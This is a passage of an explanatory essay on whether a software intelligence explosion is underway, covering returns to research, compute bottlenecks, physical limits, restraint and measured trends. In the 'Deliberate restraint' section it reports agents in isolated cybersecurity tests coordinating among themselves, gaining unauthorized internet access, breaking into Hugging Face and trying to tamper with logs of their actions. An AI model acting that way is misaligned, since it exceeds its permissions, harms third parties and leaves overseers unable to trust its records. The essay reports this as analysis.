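A model with a single r assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a strong one can.

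He avoids this by dividing AI research into many necessary tasks. Progress in AI can increase the share of these tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, or the amount of work each unit of computing power does on them, which he calls efficiency. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up the research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

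How much the remaining human tasks slow research depends on whether doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. In Thorstad's strict version of the problem, programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components but not the rest, so the whole can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same limit if research needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does 90% of the tasks with unlimited computing power, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. But at the model's central setting, where extra work on one task partly makes up for a lack of work on another, the limit is more than 360 times. Nobody has measured well how far one task can make up for another in AI research.

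One analysis estimates how fast AI capability is improving by using tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and finds the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time. If AI can do every research task up to some length and none above it, the analysis calculates that each doubling of that length would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people.

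For each condition, he calculated how many doublings follow from one doubling of research effort. An explosion requires more than one in both cases. His best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Because all the inputs are uncertain, he then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, producing an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in 7%.

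### Why 49% isn't a forecast

The 49% is the share of draws that meet Tadepalli's two conditions. He says explicitly that it isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean there is a 49% chance of a Singularity. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share.

His best estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is so close to the threshold that lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion at the central values. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. By a rough calculation from his published range, halving the central estimate of efficiency progress would cut the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 8%, and doubling it would raise the share to about 96%. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by far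 more than a factor of two.

The model also omits factors that could matter more than those it includes. It counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, which might hold them back. It also doesn't account for the extra progress AI might make if it became better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, which could make an explosion more likely. And it assumes that people will always have to do some tasks. Nobody knows how accounting for all of this would change the share.

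Even a perfect version of the model wouldn't show how likely a Singularity is within a lifetime, because its conditions determine whether progress eventually keeps accelerating, but not when this begins or how far it goes. The calculation does establish that, on the present evidence, a software intelligence explosion is plausible but can't be taken for granted. The most useful input to measure is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

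### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad thinks that this kind of growth is much less likely than its supporters suppose. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface go first, and each catch then takes longer because the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He also cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the problem is equally difficult whoever works on it.

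He is right about that, but progress need not slow down as a result. The models above already include the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Progress slows only if the research workforce grows too slowly to compensate, and an AI workforce grows whenever AI improves.

Ord describes the standard equation for research progress, which has one exponent for how much extra researchers help and another for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 0.8 and 0.5. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Because they duplicate some of each other's work, they achieve only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, which divides the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 23%. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would have fallen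 by about 29%. An explosion remains possible as long as the first exponent is larger than the second.

The history of chips offers some support for this reply. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so research effort had to grow by the same factor, which is only about four doublings. That suggests an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, so a large fall in research productivity isn't by itself evidence that r is below 1. AI software may not do as well, though, and chips also needed ever more expensive factories.

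Thorstad accepts that many supporters of the Singularity include diminishing returns in their models. He replies that a small decline becomes large when compounded over many rounds of improvement, but in the equation the growth of the AI workforce also compounds. His reply works better against the assumption that the exponents stay constant. For example, r for AI software might be 1.2 now but 0.5 once researchers have found the best algorithms. All the estimates of r come from a short period of history, so his complaint about Chalmers's use of Turing also applies to them, though less severely.

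He also argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reserves. This finding depends partly on how performance is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Ord explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This is a problem for both sides, since Chalmers concedes that his argument would also fail on some scales.

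Small experiments with self-improving AI give Thorstad some support. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving. They report that most systems that try to improve themselves without human help level off after a few rounds, and that language models often give worse answers when they revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. They know of no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

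But many of these systems change only their instructions or the program around the model. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. AI companies can also train new models, collect new data and check the results by experiment, so their research could continue long after such a loop levelled off.

Thorstad's more general objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He points out that growth that looks unstoppable often slows. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Accelerating growth does have a precedent, however, since population growth sped up for a very long time before it slowed. Ord mentions work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that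 the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the past million years.

Even if Thorstad is right that rapid growth in AI wouldn't last, he could therefore still be wrong that there will be no Singularity. If r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings and then fell well below 1, growth would slow as he expects, but AI software would already be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start.

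## What could slow or stop the process

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an intelligence explosion need not happen even if AI can do everything a human researcher can, because research may run short of something other than researchers' work. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

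In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly software would improve after AI took over all AI research, if returns to research were high and nothing else slowed progress. Using the average of three published estimates, they find that software quality would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. They leave out limits on computing power and data to keep the calculation simple.

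### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers often test an idea by training one model with it and another without it, which can take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing was used for the final training of its models. The rest was used for experiments and other training that didn't directly contribute to a public product.

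AI could greatly increase the number of researchers without adding machines for them to run experiments on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on each task meant to take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers (with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems.

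A laboratory might have 100 researchers and enough machines for 100 experiments a week. If AI increased its workforce to 100,000 but the number of machines stayed the same, there would be 1,000 researchers for each weekly experiment. They might learn far more from each experiment by choosing it carefully and working out the likely result beforehand. But if every idea needed a full-sized test, nearly all the researchers would be waiting for a machine.

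Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of machines. If it is below 1, the shortage caps what any number of researchers can achieve. The table applies the standard equation to the laboratory, assuming that researchers and machines initially carry equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effective research with 1,000 times the researchers and the same machines |
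|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330 times as much |
| 1 | About 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | About twice as much |
| 0 | No more than before |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even a billion times as many researchers would not take the laboratory past the factor of two. That limit depends on how much weight the machines carry at first. If they carried only a tenth, the limit would be a factor of ten.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, that suggests computing power and employees are good substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

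The answer depended on what they assumed researchers need. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that a near-full-sized experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

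A software intelligence explosion is possible with an elasticity of 2.58 if returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is near zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The data aren't good enough to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company used a third as much computing on research as on training every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate of 90% for experiments suggests that OpenAI used nine times as much on research as on training that year, although the two sources may define research and training differently. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimated elasticities aren't affected. But if the true ratio changed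 over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The main reply to the pessimistic result is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could reliably predict full-size results from tests at a thousandth of the size, the machines needed for one full-size test could run a thousand small ones. A one-off gain like this would raise the ceiling, but removing it would require AI to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but others may not carry over. One reason to worry is that the study in the previous section found most efficiency gains only in very large models.

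More efficient software helps less than it seems to. It reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training the largest models by the same proportion. If companies respond by training more powerful models, and useful experiments have to grow in proportion, the number that companies can run stays the same.

Ho and Whitfill looked at an intermediate case, with an elasticity of 1, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input, adding researchers alone has only about a third of the effect of adding both researchers and computing power. This cuts r, the returns to research, to about a third, so even the highest central estimate in the previous section would fall below 1, from 1.89 to 0.63. In the simple model used there, if the first doubling took 12 months, a thousandfold improvement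 would then take about 115 years instead of three and a half.

That is long enough to rule out a software intelligence explosion for anyone now alive, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. But the calculation holds hardware fixed, and companies intend to keep adding more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, companies would have a thousand times as much computing power in just under six years, or in 17 years if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year. They would also have to use the extra computing power for more experiments, not just larger models. A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent an explosion driven by software alone, but it would probably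 only delay one in which hardware improves too.

### Tasks that resist automation

A process that needs all its steps can't go much faster than the slowest one allows. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2017 paper on when automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. If most tasks become almost free but a few essential ones stay hard to improve, those few determine how fast the whole economy grows. Charles Jones has since developed the argument and calls such tasks "weak links".

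Cunningham and colleagues show how the same thing could happen inside AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each costing $1 million in computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $2 million to $1.1 million, so training is about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings the total down to $1.01 million, an efficiency gain of less than 9%. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below $1 million.

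Someone measuring progress early on would see rapid gains and might conclude that an explosion had begun. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It could also end because the process that AI improves is already close to perfect. For example, if the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic already use 50% of a chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double.

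They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A program can quickly test whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing whether a new design for the model is better takes much more work. People may also still be needed for their "taste", their judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

The tenfold limit in the previous section assumes that people keep doing 10% of the tasks, but AI could take over these difficult tasks later. If the human share fell to 1%, the limit would rise to 100 times, and at 0.1% it would be 1,000 times. How quickly the limit rises therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting a prediction that automated engineers would solve whatever problems still prevented the automation of everything else.

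That prediction assumes what is in dispute, since the tasks that delay the engineers might include the ones needed to automate the rest. But it has some theoretical support. According to Chan and colleagues, the same group found in a later paper that automation could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

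Some steps take time no matter who does them. The longest training runs now last three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. How much this limits progress depends on how much each generation improves. If each improved capability by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, or a little over 12 years. If each doubled capability, a thousandfold increase would take about ten generations, or two and a half years.

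Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by reaching the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. Long training runs seem likely to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since even four generations a year could add up to very rapid progress. It would be more serious if there were a task AI never learned to do, because that could hold research to a fixed multiple of today's speed and prevent an explosion altogether. If AI eventually learned the task, the explosion would be delayed by however long that took, for which there is no reliable estimate.

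### Factories, laboratories and clinics

Better hardware could keep an explosion going after software alone had stalled. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes AI improving its own software from two slower kinds of feedback, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips. A company can use improved software almost immediately, but someone has to manufacture a better chip before it can be used, which may require building a new factory. Chan and colleagues therefore expect each round of hardware improvement to take years.

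Cunningham and colleagues observe that software progress has historically depended on growing supplies of computing power, and that a lack of electricity, capital or wider economic growth may limit future supplies. But better AI earns its developers more revenue, which they can spend on chips. The researchers think this is clearly happening already, and it could speed up progress in AI well before it affected national economic growth.

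Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or some other resource. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and that those machines would probably find new sources. If so, an intelligence explosion would go a long way before resource shortages stopped it. A shortage of computing power could still delay its start, if the first systems able to do AI research need more than anyone can supply at the time.

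The physical world is a much bigger obstacle to what people hope to get from a Singularity. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the "broad" abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, because only the narrow ones are needed to keep the process going. For example, AI might become superhuman at making models more efficient without becoming much better at treating dementia.

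A lack of suitable data could slow or stop the process. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have found a substitute. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks them, and the model learns from the ones that worked. In biology, checking an attempt often requires an experiment on living cells, which is slower, more expensive and less reliable.

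Even an AI that understood biology very well would have to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new treatment takes 12 years to develop: three years for analysis and design, and nine for laboratory work and clinical trials. If AI did the analysis and design a thousand times faster, the treatment would take nine years and about one day. If it also planned the experiments better and made half of them unnecessary, the treatment might take four and a half years. That would be a big improvement, but development would still be less than three times as fast as before.

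The same applies to neuroscience, and so to uploading. Before offering gradual uploading, doctors would want to know whether patients with artificial neurons still had their memories and personalities ten years later, which would take ten years to find out. Researchers could replace some trials with simulations, but they would first need a brain simulation they could trust, and producing one is most of the problem of uploading. Patients willing to accept more risk could have the procedure sooner.

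Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. But they also say that even AI that is superhuman in every field might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, obtaining specialized materials and complying with regulations would still take time. Someone who expects a Singularity in 2045 therefore has no good reason to expect uploading in 2046. These delays wouldn't postpone the Singularity itself, because AI research doesn't depend on clinical trials.

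### Deliberate restraint

People might also choose not to let the process continue. Chalmers calls this a motivational "defeater". His argument for superintelligence leaves out defeaters of this kind, as well as situational ones, which are unfavourable circumstances.

Situational defeaters include disasters such as a global war, a nanotechnology accident, or a catastrophe caused by AI itself. Whether a disaster prevents a Singularity or delays it depends on how much survives. For example, if a war destroyed the world's few advanced chip factories, progress might stop until they were rebuilt.

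Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. People may lose interest in building human-level AI as it gets closer, or governments may use laws, money or military force to stop its development. The machines might also refuse to create successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because they realized that more capable successors would not be in their interests. One machine that badly wanted to create a successor could be enough to restart the process, but if other machines already existed, they might be able to stop it.

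Chalmers doubts that active prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the risks of an intelligence explosion would not lead the US government to try to prevent human-level AI, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Slowing the process may be easier than forbidding it. Chalmers suggests designing the first human-level systems to be strongly averse to creating further systems, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow another. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability increases and compulsory pauses when AI reaches particular levels.

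Events in 2026 have made restraint look less hypothetical. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that year, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

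These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop work they could have continued. They provide little evidence about whether companies would still hold back when a competitor was about to overtake them. A short pause also makes little difference to the date of a Singularity. If every company stopped for three months and then carried on exactly as before, any Singularity would come three months later. If only one company stopped, its competitors could continue, and the delay might be shorter.

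A lasting speed limit would slow progress much more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software doubles in quality nine times in about 17 months. If governments allowed only one doubling a year, those nine would take nine years, and progress couldn't accelerate while the limit held. But the limit would have to apply in every country able to develop such systems, and governments would need a way to check whether others were obeying it. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing these checks in advance, along with ways to pause particular AI research in data centres, because an explosion could be over before governments finished negotiating.

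## What measured trends show

People would have more time to prepare for an intelligence explosion if they could see one coming. Some forecasters look for signs of one in decades-long trends, such as the falling price of computing. Others measure how much AI already contributes to AI research.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil relies mainly on long trends. His "law of accelerating returns" builds on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Transistors can't keep shrinking forever, so he tracks a more general measure, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Tyler Emerson, commenting on *Singularity draft review* (2005) by the economist John Quiggin, explains that this number had grown exponentially for a century, through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum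 tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected nanotubes to take over once integrated circuits reached their limits.

He also thinks that the growth rate keeps rising. According to a summary of his 2005 book on the website Fourmilab, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by around 2020. By around 2030, scientists would have copied the brain's structure closely enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation, and runaway growth in AI would follow. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his usual predictions that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

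Computing has become cheaper at roughly the pace Kurzweil expected. In a Spectator review of his 2024 book, Honigmann writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion some two decades later. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or about 12 doublings, one every 20 months. This is ordinary exponential growth, though, and two figures aren't enough to tell whether the rate has risen.

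The prediction about the brain milestone has held up less well. At 48 billion computations a second per dollar, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^13 computations a second, roughly a twentieth of the lowest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's range for emulating a brain. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, but not for the reason he gave, because the AI systems that now write and program came from machine learning and not from copying the brain.

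His trend is even weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Prices fell for a century while people were in charge of designing each generation of machines, so if they keep falling the same way, that won't show that machines are about to take over the design work.

### Cheap computing and the wider economy

In 2005 Quiggin took Moore's law seriously and saw no sign that it was slowing, but he doubted that cheaper computing would transform everything else. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, though anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

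If computing power doubles every two years, it becomes about a thousand times cheaper in 20 years. Quiggin points out that computers might then do mostly what they do now, at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. He adds that digital technology might instead take over one industry after another, and each would then improve at the pace of computing. In communications, he says, technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to 70%.

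Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose computing makes up 1% of the economy and its price halves ten times. With an elasticity of 1, people buy twice as much after each halving, so spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.41 times as much each time, and spending falls to a thirty-second of its original level. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending grows 32-fold, and computing makes up about a quarter of the economy if the rest stays the same size.

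Quiggin calls this a "knife-edge" because the economy keeps growing at its familiar rate of about 3% a year only if the elasticity is very close to 1. In 2005 he thought the true figure was a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he didn't rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

He has since republished the review twice. In October 2026 it appeared as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". A month later, in a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied the argument to AI companies. The price of running AI models is falling fast and demand is growing, but nobody knows whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. Superintelligent agents would let AI take over the economy. Without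 them, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave most other fields largely unaffected, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found this outcome "a bit more plausible", citing evidence that spending on AI use was levelling off.

This is a good reason not to infer a transformed economy from cheap computing, but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since AI research could accelerate while most industries hardly changed. However, if customers stopped increasing their spending on AI, companies would have less money for chips, and research would probably slow.

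### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a Singularity in national statistics. He uses the word to mean a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI. He sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years.

In his model, businesses produce goods with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour, it makes up a growing share of what businesses use, and the economy increasingly consists of computers helping to produce more computers. In one simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and passes the top of the chart after about 70 years.

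Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear if the real economy is heading this way.

| Sign of an approaching economic Singularity | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | No. Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly |
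| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity accelerates in other industries because official figures miss improvements in computing | No |

For the two signs that did appear, Nordhaus calculated how long the trend would take to reach the level at which growth takes off in his model. Capital's share of income would reach it around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. He concluded that the Singularity is not near, and kept that conclusion in the final version of the article, published in 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about that version, summarizes its result as "not before 2100".

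The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them using public statistics. But the productivity figures in the working paper stop in 2014, long before AI could write software. Extending a trend in a straight line is also a poor way to predict when an event will happen if that event is supposed to involve acceleration.

A more basic problem is that Nordhaus's model does not include machines designing better machines. As Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies years before it visibly affected national income, so Nordhaus's results are evidence against an economic Singularity in the next few decades but are little help in predicting how AI research will develop.

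### METR's time horizons

METR's tests, which find the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, come closer to the question. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this "time horizon" at about 3.5 minutes of a skilled person's work for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. (In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

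The horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, so progress on these tasks has sped up. But AI companies also bought far more chips and hired many more people after 2024, so we can't tell from the horizon how much of the gain came from AI contributing to research.

METR has also reached the limit of what its tests can measure. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It can tell that a model has passed that point, but not by how much. This is a serious gap because research projects often take weeks or months. A working month is about 160 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would need a little over three doublings to reach one month. That would take about 10 months at the faster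 rate and 21 at the slower one.

### What companies report about their own research

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. They might overestimate Claude's contribution, and nobody outside the company has checked.

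Even if the figure is accurate, it can't keep rising as fast as it did. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it is now 26%, so even quadrupling would take it past 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks) put the figure at about 4. These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because they rely on people's own impressions and because eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Still, Cunningham and colleagues think the upward trend is clear.

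AI gets mixed results on tests of research skill. It usually beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but it fails most of the complex debugging problems. In one study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, but another study found weaknesses in how AI chose ideas and carried them out.

So far, AI has not produced a large and lasting increase in the pace of research. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, which is compatible with AI having made research 30 or 50% faster. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam looked at company data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His interpretation is a reason to be cautious about the more dramatic figures, although flat results on one company's tasks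 don't rule out progress elsewhere.

### Automation and acceleration

AI could lead a quarter of the research without doubling its speed, because AI's share of the work doesn't determine how fast the work goes. Research could also speed up without continuing to accelerate.

Two hypothetical AI companies have software that doubles in capability every 12 months. Company A hands 90% of its research to AI. Its doubling time drops to 6 months and stays there, because the remaining 10% of the work and the shortage of computing power prevent any further gain. Company B hands over only 10%. It sees no immediate change, but each improvement in its AI helps with the next, so every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

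| | Company A (AI does 90%) | Company B (AI does 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes | 6 months | 12 months |
| Eighth doubling takes | 6 months | 5.7 months |
| Seventeenth doubling takes | 6 months | 2.2 months |
| Time to complete 17 doublings | 102 months | 100 months |

Only Company B is accelerating, but Company A is ahead for the first eight years and looks like the one having an intelligence explosion. The example is artificial, since a company with more automation would probably also have stronger feedback, but it shows why a figure like 26% isn't enough on its own to tell whether an intelligence explosion is happening.

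Company A's growth would also speed up while it was automating, with its doubling time falling from 12 months to 10, then 8, then 6. To tell this from an explosion, an observer would have to check whether the doubling time kept falling after the company had automated everything it could. They would also have to subtract the effect of extra staff and chips, which can speed up research without any feedback from AI.

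### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this feedback directly. They ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that better AI would be enough to keep progress speeding up even if companies added no staff or computing power. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the strict sense of "Singularity", in which capability becomes infinite.)

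Their calculation has three parts. The first is how much research it takes to improve AI software. They estimate that the software's efficiency and the research effort behind it have both tripled each year. To keep the same pace, researchers therefore have to double their effort each time efficiency doubles.

The second is how much more capable the models become. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

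The third is how much those extra points help with research. For AI to supply the doubled effort by itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from the productivity gains that AI engineers report, that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about one and a half times as productive, so progress would slow down without more people and chips.

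They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. But they think it is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. One of the estimates they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the estimate of 9% is already above it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were also growing tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

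Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, which seems right. It is useful mainly because it measures the feedback rather than the amount of automation. On their preferred figures, AI research in 2026 is more like Company A than Company B.

### Has the Singularity begun?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the Singularity has begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". In 2026 he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into other organizations' computers and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science's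 *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

Musk's examples are evidence of how capable AI has become, but not of how quickly it is improving or whether AI is causing the improvement. Skilled people could have broken into the same systems, and a mathematical proof improves the next model only if it helps with AI research.

Altman says AI has been advancing along an exponential curve, with no single moment that marks the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. But steady exponential growth can continue for decades with people doing all the research, as the falling price of computing shows. His description fits the loose sense of "Singularity", a period of rapid and unpredictable change, and hardly anyone would dispute that 2026 belongs to such a period. Khaleej Times' *What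 is the AI singularity?* (2026) warns readers not to take his remark as confirmation that OpenAI has a system able to improve itself endlessly.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people on an exponential curve always feel that they have reached a critical point. This is because each number in a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, so past growth always looks slow compared with what comes next. Seth thinks we will be able to identify a Singularity only in hindsight. That may be too pessimistic, since a doubling time that kept shrinking would at least be a warning, but he is right that feeling we are at a turning point doesn't show that we are at one.

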